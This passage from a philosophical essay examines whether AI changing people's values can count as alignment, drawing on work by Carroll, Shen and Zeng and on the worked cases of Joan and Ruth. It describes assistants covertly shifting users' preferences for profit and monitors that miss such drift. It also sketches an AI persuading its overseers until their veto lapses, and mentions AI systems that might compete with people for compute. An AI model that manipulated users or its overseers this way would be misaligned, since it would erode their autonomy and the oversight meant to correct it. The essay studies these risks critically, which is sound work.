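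The two strictest definitions avoid these failures, but they severely limit what the AI can do. One forbids the AI from altering the course of Bob's state of mind at all, so it can do little except leave him alone. The other, ParetoUD (short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable), permits only influence that every possible version of the person would accept. For Bob and many others, no influence meets that standard, so the AI does nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and say that where no unambiguously good action exists, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

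These are toy cases, constructed to show that each definition can fail. They don't show how often it would fail with real people. Two features of the model also limit what it can show about values. First, θ includes beliefs, so an AI that told Joan the truth about battery hens and changed her mind about eggs would count as influencing her. Second, influence means any departure from how she would have developed without the AI, and it is hard to establish how someone who uses it every day would have developed without it.

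The same mathematics can also describe both good and bad influence. Bob's numbers could describe a boy who hates piano practice but, once he can play, is glad that somebody made him do it. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in this way while keeping the formal structure can make the influence look desirable. So no formula over the person's states of mind can determine by itself which influence an aligned AI is allowed to have.

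Much of their criticism is of one-way alignment, where developers assume that preferences are fixed. People's preferences can still change under this assumption, but nobody has decided which preferences count, so the training method determines this by default. By their analysis, recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come close to optimizing real-time reward, and the usual training on human ratings resembles optimizing final reward, since raters judge a response after it has affected them. One-way definitions therefore have the same loophole, but under a two-way definition the change in people's preferences can also look like progress.

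### Do the frameworks leave the loophole open?

Shen and colleagues do not tell people to adopt an AI's values in either version of their framework. They name human values as the goal of alignment and warn, following earlier work on social agents, that AI may turn out neither humane nor desirable if nobody asks about its long-term cognitive and social effects. A retailer that set out to change Joan's weights would not be following their advice.

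However, the text does not rule the retailer's conduct out, for three reasons.

First, the goal of alignment can change. In the 2024 version, aligning an AI with human values means that it does what people morally ought to do "as defined by individuals or society". If using AI changes how a society defines this, an AI that has not changed could become aligned. The 2025 version by Shen and colleagues describes the AI-to-human direction as ensuring that AI systems' values "match" those of humans, and they could match because either the AI's values or the humans' values changed.

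Second, Shen and colleagues propose forecasting human values and preparing AI for them, but Carroll and colleagues' model shows that this does not specify which forecast to use. A forecast could describe how Joan's values would develop without the assistant or how they will develop with it. An assistant that serves the first forecast follows the natural-shifts definition, which has the faults already described. One that serves the second lets its own influence set its target. Continuously updating the AI, as Shen and colleagues recommend, does not solve this problem, for the same reason that relearning Bob's wishes does not.

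Third, the safeguards monitor the AI, not the person. To safeguard "co-adaptation", Shen and colleagues recommend override mechanisms, training exercises, and monitoring tools that learn an AI system's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. These would be useful against a system that starts seeking power. But an assistant that fills Joan's basket in ten seconds every Friday never departs from its normal behaviour, so the tools would flag nothing, even if she cared a little less each month about choosing for herself. Shen and colleagues call for continuous study of AI's influence on people, but they don't say what finding would count as a failure of alignment.

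They also cite Carroll and colleagues' paper, in 2024 for the claim that human preferences may change as AI advances, and in 2025 to support a "more dynamic and reciprocal understanding of alignment". The paper supports "dynamic" but not "reciprocal". Throughout it, designers adjust the AI, and the open question is which of a person's changing preferences the AI should serve. Its results are a reason to be very careful about letting alignment change people's preferences.

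So the charge holds in a limited form. The frameworks do not recommend changing people's values to suit AI, but they give no criterion for counting such a change as a failure. The 2025 definition's emphasis on human agency comes closest to providing one, and would provide one if Shen and colleagues said what agency requires.

### "But values do change"

The best defence of the two-way view is that the one-way view wrongly assumes people's values are fixed. Tzeng and Dignum argue that values and behaviour shape each other, and that a system aligned with a fixed objective may fail as its surroundings change. If a society comes to care more about the environment, an AI still working from the old priorities will serve it badly.

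Kanwal and Tran collect a great deal of evidence that people's values and preferences depend on their circumstances. Large international surveys find that values differ between generations, in ways closely linked to economic security. As people get older, they tend to give more weight to close relationships. Choosing something can make a person like it more, especially if her preference was weak. The wording of a question also affects the answer, since people favour a medical treatment more when the question mentions survival rates than when it mentions death rates. Kanwal and Tran conclude that no system that structures people's choices is neutral, and that preventing AI from influencing preferences is an implausible goal.

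A defender of the two-way definition can add that keeping people's values fixed also does harm. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot serves those preferences faithfully, it will encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Anyone who insists that people's values must never change seems committed to opposing Charlie's recovery.

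All of this is true, so alignment can't mean matching a person's values as they stood on a particular day. But it does not show that a change in her values should count towards alignment. An AI system may need to keep up with her changing values, as a tailor needs to measure a growing boy again each year, but it doesn't follow that the system could do its job equally well by changing her values to suit it.

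Aligning AI is harder than tailoring because AI may fit people's values partly by changing them, as a corset shapes the waist. Checking the fit again would then confirm it without showing how it came about. But this difficulty comes from AI's influence on values, and an account that treated values as changing while ignoring that influence would face it just as much. The defence therefore establishes only that AI must keep up with people as they change.

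### Repairing the definition

The definition could be repaired by specifying whose standard counts. The strong version of this repair is Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward, which requires someone to pick the correct standard, the question Gabriel found hardest. A weaker version rules out only the AI's own objective as the standard. Under this rule, the fact that the retailer's assistant gives speed a weight of 0.7 could not justify a change in Joan's weights, though other reasons might. The company therefore could not cite the match between her weights and the assistant's as evidence that the change was good. The rule does not settle whether Joan's June or December weights should be the standard.

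It also helps to specify what about a person may change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately adjust people to suit an algorithm in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Methods that learn from human comparisons have to assume how people make them. For example, suppose a rater watches two clips of a car that earns one point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. She might prefer the clip with more points or the one with better driving decisions. If the algorithm assumes she is judging one way and she is judging the other, it learns the wrong thing from her choice.

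The researchers therefore tried training people to compare in the assumed way, showing them the relevant quantities, and rewording the question. The first two brought people's answers close to the assumed pattern, but rewording helped only in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people asked to apply their training to a new task did not follow one of the patterns they had been taught, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.

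This is a clear case of fitting humans to AI, and it is harmless because the researchers set out to change how people express their wishes, not the wishes themselves. They could hold the underlying rewards fixed because the task had a known scoring rule. Joan's values have no such rule, so an assistant that taught her to state her wishes more clearly might also change them without anyone noticing. It is still worth including the distinction between changing wishes and changing how people express them in the definition.

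Another repair is to record people's values before they start using a system. Joan's case shows the benefit, since Y is worth 7.2 by her December weights and only 4.2 by her June ones. Carroll and colleagues' objections to initial reward are serious, but they apply to an AI that maximises the recorded values. The retailer could instead use the record as a check. It would keep serving Joan by her current values and report both figures, and a large difference between them would be a reason to find out what had happened. Used this way, the record would not have led an AI to push Derek into poetry or keep Charlie ill.

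The record would be imperfect. Many people already use AI every day, so it is too late to measure them before they start. Tzeng and Dignum point out that people make short-term compromises and tend to return to their values later. A single reading in a busy month could therefore show Joan caring more about speed than she usually does. Several readings would be better, although the questions themselves may affect her.

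The remaining repair is to penalise influence, by deducting points each week for every unit by which the assistant has shifted Joan's weights. In the version where the assistant gains 0.4 points a week by changing her, her weight on own judgement moves by 0.5, so any penalty above 0.8 per unit removes the incentive. But if Y had scored 10 for speed instead of 9, the gain would be 1.1 a week and the penalty would have to exceed 2.2. A penalty large enough for every case starts to resemble Carroll and colleagues' constrained definition, under which the assistant does little at all. It would also penalise the assistant for teaching her son to cook if he came to care more about what he eats.

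Kanwal and Tran try to be more selective. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' model, theirs separates beliefs from preferences. It also separates what the AI does from how its designers set up the interaction. They want the AI to improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is *inner coherence*, which caps the conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another is *reflective endorsement*, which caps how much she would object to the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences.

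Joan's drift passes both tests. By her final weights, Y is worth 7.2 and X only 4.4, so she looks back without regret. Her inner conflict has probably fallen too, since she used to be torn on Friday evenings between wanting to get it over with and wanting to choose for herself, and now she just wants to get it over with. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the person judging the change has already been changed by it. Kanwal and Tran also require that changes in people's values be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation, and these conditions would have to rule out a case like Joan's. They depend on an account of which influences are legitimate, which control theory cannot supply.

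A more modest repair, which none of these authors proposes, needs no such account. It splits any change in the gap into the part due to the person and the part due to the AI:

person's part = old gap − gap between her new values and the old AI
AI's part = gap between her new values and the old AI − new gap

When Joan drifts to 0.3, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0. The gap between her new values and the old assistant is also 0, so her part of the reduction is 0.5 and the assistant's is 0. The assistant does deserve credit if Joan becomes a vegetarian, her weight on animal welfare rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the assistant follows her from 0.2 to 0.6. The gap is 0 before and after, so looking only at the gap would suggest that the assistant had achieved nothing. The split gives −0.4 for Joan's part and +0.4 for the assistant's.

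Under a definition that counts only the AI's part, people's values could change by any amount without the change counting as alignment. An assistant could still cheat by pushing Joan from 0.8 to 0.1 and then moving from 0.3 to 0.1 itself, which would earn it 0.2 for moving toward a value it had caused her to hold. To detect that, the retailer would have to compare her with similar customers who still order by telephone.

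## When would it be right for people to change their values because of AI?

A change in someone's values can be good even if the AI system involved deserves no credit for it. For example, Joan might come to care more about animals because her assistant answered her questions about hens honestly, and she might be a better person for it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should avoid both changing people's values illegitimately and preventing legitimate change.

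People who welcome some change because of AI make at least three different claims:

- AI may help people see their own values better.
- AI may have interests that people should weigh.
- People should fit their values to what AI does.

Only the last would make AI the standard for human values.

### Technology has changed morality before

All three claims have a precedent of sorts in the philosophy of technology. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) argue that technology affects how people make moral decisions, relate to others, and perceive situations. Their six mechanisms include adding options, changing the cost of a decision, and enabling new relationships. For example, when a call abroad cost a day's wages, a son who phoned his mother twice a year was doing well. Now that the call is free, she may reasonably feel neglected if he still phones only twice a year.

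New concepts can help change people's values. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) gives the example of brain death, an idea whose moral implications became clear only as medical technology developed. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, by Hopster and colleagues, examines four historical episodes in which technology played a notable part in radically changing a group's morality.

van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, offer an account of why this happens. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as devices for evaluating things, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. If that is right, a value that served people well can fit a new situation badly, and revising it may be sensible.

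None of this shows that a particular change is good. *Understanding value change* separates descriptive accounts of how values change from normative accounts of whether they should, and treats the two as relatively independent. The price of phone calls may explain why the mother expects more of her son, but it doesn't determine what he owes her.

### Seeing one's own values better

Suppose Joan says she chooses shops only on price. An AI asks why she stopped going to the cheapest one, and she remembers that it sacked her neighbour for being ill. She realises she also cares how shops treat their staff. She has corrected her belief about her values, but the values themselves are the same as before.

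*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes such a system. A language model guides people through a dialogue that helps them put their values into words, in order to tell an AI agent how to act. The paper relies on research suggesting that people in unfamiliar situations don't have ready-made preferences, but form them by reflecting on values they already hold.

An AI's questions can create the values they seem to uncover. Kanwal and Tran treat every attempt to elicit a preference as influencing how it forms. If the AI says that fairness seems to matter a lot to Joan, she may agree because the description is flattering. One check is whether the value explains anything she did before the conversation. Joan left the shop over her neighbour's dismissal, which is fairly good evidence that she already cared about fairness.

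Sharma and colleagues add a limit on what the AI should do, drawing on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgements risks disempowering them, even if it means well. For example, it may ask Joan why she left the shop, but it should not tell her what kind of person she is.

### Weighing an AI's interests

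Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as aligning AI with human needs. He asks what people owe to their "potential synthetic descendants", and finds echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines. He wants alignment to help machines understand what, or perhaps who, they are, and thinks this could secure a bright future for people who share the world with more capable minds.

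His request concerns needs, which are different from values. Parents rearrange their lives around a baby's needs without coming to want everything the baby wants. In the same way, people could take an AI's needs into account while rejecting its goals.

Whether AI has any needs of its own is a separate matter. Degroot notes that researchers can now find patterns inside language models that seem to correspond to concepts, and he warns against assuming that chatbots cannot think. But a system can represent something without caring about it, as a weather model represents storms. Degroot also says that the colonial echoes should make people rethink alignment even if machines never think as people do. That position is coherent, since things can go well or badly for a hen, which doesn't think as people do either, but it needs some evidence that the same is true of the machine.

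In *Against Safety and Alignment*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, the devoted robot in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, and argues that if people ever create conscious AI with human-like capacities, they must give it enough self-respect to see itself as an equal partner. It would need the freedom and the motivation to choose against human interests, even if a more servile AI would be perfectly happy. This is an objection to aligning such an AI to people, but it doesn't imply that people should adopt the AI's values, since equal partners can disagree.

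The head of Microsoft's AI division takes the opposite view in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He argues that people have extended rights to others because they recognised a shared conscious experience, whereas an AI can be trained to act as if it had an inner life without having one. He adds that if developers train AI systems to doubt whether they have moral status, the systems may put their own welfare first and compete with people for computing power. He quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects so many artificial beings with morally important interests that those interests would soon outweigh everyone else's.

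If a developer ran 100 billion copies of a conscious AI, and each copy counted for a tenth as much as a person, together they would count for as much as 10 billion people, more than are alive today. The Microsoft executive calls such an outcome unacceptable. That is a strong reason not to build these systems, but it is not evidence that they would lack interests once built. Weighing interests also doesn't have to mean adding them up. For example, a large country may not take a small neighbour's water just because more of its citizens are thirsty.

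If AI turned out to have interests, people who took them into account would mostly be applying an existing value to a newly recognised case. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong and learns that lobsters feel pain might stop boiling them alive without changing her view of cruelty.

### Keeping pace with AI

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to asking people to fit their values to AI. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, would have no good reason to keep conventional human values, so imposing those values on it from one side will fail. They conclude that human values must also change to "keep pace with" AI, and that people and AI should shape the values of a shared society together.

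Zeng and colleagues intend the shared values only for AI that has reached at least human-level general intelligence, because less capable AI could not help design them. A retailer therefore can't cite the proposal to excuse what its shopping assistant does to Joan today. Humans keep the final decision, and external oversight sets limits that the AI may not cross. The principles for humans include empathy, respect for life, respect for AI's privacy, and adapting the law. Those for AI include altruism, safety and mechanisms of constraint, and both sides should trust each other. Zeng and colleagues are thus mostly asking people to extend familiar values to a new kind of being, as Degroot does.

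However, their appeal to keeping pace with AI is a poor reason for changing values. Suppose that each new generation of AI cares less about privacy than the last. People who kept pace would care less about it too, but they couldn't learn from the speed of the change whether privacy matters.

Zeng and colleagues offer peace as a better reason. They argue that if people and superintelligence agree on shared values, the AI will have good grounds for living in harmony with people, though they admit that nothing can guarantee it. This supports reaching an agreement, which people can do without changing their values. For example, two villages with different religions can agree on how to share a well without either converting.

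Shaping values together can also conflict with leaving the final decision to humans. Suppose a committee can veto an AI's plans, but over ten years the AI persuades its members that the things they used to veto are harmless. The committee still has its veto but never uses it. Zeng and colleagues want better methods for seeing what values an AI has, partly so that people can adjust their own in response. The committee would benefit more from using those methods to decide what to resist.

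Opponents of fitting human values to AI fear that those values will lose detail. *The message hidden within the pattern* describes a "reverse alignment problem" that happens through what the philosopher C. T. Nguyen calls value capture, when people quietly adopt a simple measure of a value as the value itself. A woman who took up running because she liked the woods may end up caring about the weekly score on her watch. She has mostly kept the part of her old value that a machine could count, rather than found a new one.

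### A writer who no longer cares about style

Most changes will be less dramatic than an agreement with a superintelligence. Ruth, for example, has written magazine columns for ten years and used to spend a morning reworking a paragraph that didn't sound like her. She took the same trouble over letters and a speech at her brother's wedding, so having her own style was a value in Schwartz's sense, not just a preference about columns.

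Ruth, a magazine columnist, started using an AI assistant two years ago. At first it corrected her commas, and now it writes her first drafts. Each month she accepted more of its smooth sentences, though it never argued that style was unimportant. Meanwhile the magazine, knowing that its writers use AI, halved its fee per column and doubled the number of columns it wanted. The assistant's maker charges by use. Ruth now says, sincerely, that she no longer cares whether anyone could tell her sentences from somebody else's, and she likes having her evenings free.

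Was this a good way for her values to change? Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several tests:

- *Endorsement*: she would approve of the change on reflection.
- *Reasons*: she changed because of reasons and not because of manipulation.
- *Adaptation*: she has not stopped wanting something merely because it was out of reach.
- *Reversal*: she could go back.
- *Profit*: nobody who gains from the change steered her into it.

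### Would she endorse the change?

Ruth easily passes Kanwal and Tran's version of the test, which makes her present self the judge. The Ruth of two years ago would have been dismayed by the change.

The main objection is that the assistant helped shape the person who now approves of its influence, as happened when Joan drifted towards speed. There are several replies.

Something always shapes reflection. Ruth learned to care about style from a schoolteacher who read her essays aloud, and nobody thinks this disqualifies her earlier judgement. Her example shows that outside influence is not automatically bad, but not that the assistant's influence was as good as the teacher's.

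Ruth could also reflect at a distance. She could give up the assistant for three months, reread her old columns, and talk to writers who have never used one. If she still didn't care about style, her approval would count for more. But the break might be hard to interpret. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people who rely on AI will find it increasingly hard and uncomfortable to manage without it, until some experience their dependence as a preference, an end state it calls "preference inversion". The prediction is theoretical, but if it is right, Ruth might return to the assistant because unaided writing had become unpleasant, and mistake this for a settled view about style.

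She could also have set the standard in advance. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, count how people want their preferences to change as one of their preferences. Before she began, Ruth might have said that she wouldn't mind caring less about style if she found something better to care about, but would mind if it happened through laziness. That standard would leave her room to grow, and the assistant would have had no part in setting it. But people are bad at foreseeing what they will come to love, and many gardeners would have been appalled at twenty to learn that they would take up gardening.

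Finally, somebody could tell her how the change came about. Suppose she sees a record of two years of suggestions, in which the share she accepted rose from one in ten to nine in ten and the sentences grew more alike. If this doesn't bother her, her approval is better supported than before, but if she is horrified, her approval depended on not knowing how she had changed.

Together, these replies make endorsement useful evidence, but none makes it sufficient. They work only if Ruth does the reflecting herself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers systems that infer what people would come to want if they thought harder, and acknowledges that this leaves open what to do when someone's values genuinely change. If the assistant predicted that Ruth would approve on reflection, it would be relying on its own model of her, built from two years in which she mostly pressed "accept".

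### Did she change for reasons?

Many outside influences can change people's views without making those views any less their own. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) takes philosophy as the model for such changes and contrasts it with digital rhetoric, which tends to undermine people's ownership of what they think. If the assistant had argued that a strong style distracts readers, answered Ruth's objections and convinced her, her new view would still be her own by this standard.

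However, many good changes in values don't come from reasons. A new father doesn't reason his way into caring about his daughter. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle's view that moral education shapes desire through habit, and most people acquired their honesty that way. Reasons can also mislead, as when a salesman mentions only the true facts that favour the sale.

Ruth did something differently every day until she felt differently about it, without anyone arguing with her or deceiving her. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) treats deciding what counts as a legitimate change as a central difficulty for AI assistants. Ruth's change fails a test that requires reasons but passes one that only forbids manipulation. The looser test fits ordinary life better, but it is a weak safeguard here, because an assistant that finishes people's sentences has little need to persuade them in order to change their values.

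### Has she given up on what she could not have?

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. People's preferences can also adapt to what they can get, and Gabriel gave these adaptive preferences as the reason for not trusting what people seem to want. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value under structural inequality, because unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept, and whether they speak up for themselves. If a woman has never seen anyone like her get promoted, her lack of interest in a promotion is weak evidence that she wouldn't want one if she thought she could get it.

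This test is harder for Ruth to pass. At the new fee, she would lose half her income if she went back to writing four columns a month in her own way. Her ability may also have declined with disuse, which would make going back harder each year. She may have stopped caring about style because it had become harder to keep writing in her own.

But everyone adapts their wishes to their circumstances, often wisely. A footballer who injures his knee and comes to love bowls has adapted to a limit, and his friends would be wrong to pity him. Calling a person's contentment adaptive also overrules her judgment about her own life, which well-meaning outsiders do too readily. So it is better to change the person's options than to diagnose her. The magazine could offer Ruth her old terms for six months. If she took them and began fussing over paragraphs again, her indifference had probably been sour grapes.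 If she declined, that would be weaker evidence that her indifference was sincere, since people who have gone without something for long enough may stop considering it.

### Can she go back?

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) holds that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as flourishing, which it associates with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. It warns that an AI might do what someone asks while gradually making them less able to ask for something else.

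Ruth can still revise her values. She can write unaided, and she can reread ten years of her columns to recall how she sounded. Revising them would be slow, and the longer she waited, the slower it would be.

This test has a problem, because some of the best changes are difficult to reverse. Someone who has learned how battery hens live can't easily go back to not minding, and doesn't want to. Some bad changes are easy to reverse, but people never get round to it. It also matters what Ruth would have lost. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values, or to act on them. In their example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. Losing a distinctive writing style may be similar for most people. It would be disempowering by Ruth's earlier values, because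 writing that way was how she acted on something she valued, but not by her present ones. Applying the test therefore requires already having decided which of these values count.

### Who gained from the change?

The company that makes the assistant earns more when Ruth hands over more of her work. Teng and colleagues found that participants' moral judgements were still shifted 14 days after talking to a chatbot. They warn of severe consequences if companies put profit ahead of users' wellbeing when they design such systems.

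Yet the company may never have thought about Ruth's style. Carroll and colleagues expect most AI systems that people use to affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. A developer can steer people without planning to, by rewarding a system for something that rises when people change. It therefore matters what the company trained its assistant to increase. If it was the share of suggestions that people accept, the training would have favoured whatever raised that share, which could include weakening a writer's attachment to her own style.

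Profiting from changing someone's values is still only a warning sign. A piano teacher is paid to make a child love music and does the child good, and a sincere zealot may do great harm without gaining anything.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Result for Ruth | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Passes now, but would have failed two years ago | The assistant may have shaped the judge |
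| Reasons | Fails if reasons are required, passes if only manipulation is forbidden | Many good changes come from habit or experience |
| Adaptation | Probably fails, because her old way of working no longer pays | Adjusting to limits is often wise |
| Reversal | Passes, less clearly each year | Some good changes are hard to reverse |
| Profit | Fails if the company trained the assistant on accepted suggestions | Paid influence can be good, and unpaid influence bad |

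Counting passes and failures would be a mistake, partly because the tests are not independent. The more completely Ruth has adapted, the more sincerely she will approve, so a change that does worse on the adaptation test will do better on the endorsement test.

The answer depends on who is asking. If a friend wonders whether to urge Ruth to recover her old ambition, her present view should carry the most weight, because she is an adult who likes her evenings and has no duty to keep her old style. If the assistant's maker wonders whether its product is acceptable, her contentment is a poor defence, because the product helped to cause it. The company has to look at how the change happened, what it trained the assistant to increase, and how easily she could reverse the change. The magazine is responsible for the fee. The company may have been wrong to build something that changed Ruth in this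 way, even if she did nothing wrong in changing.

None of the tests depends on whether Ruth's values now resemble the assistant's. If a good argument had led her to share the assistant's taste for smooth sentences, and her old terms were still available to her, the change would be acceptable because of the argument and the availability of those terms.

The company could make the results less doubtful at little expense. It could have asked Ruth, before she started, what she would hate to lose. It could also leave one column in eight for her to write alone, and show her twice a year how her recent columns compare with the old ones. She might glance at the comparison, decide the new columns are fine, and turn the feature off.
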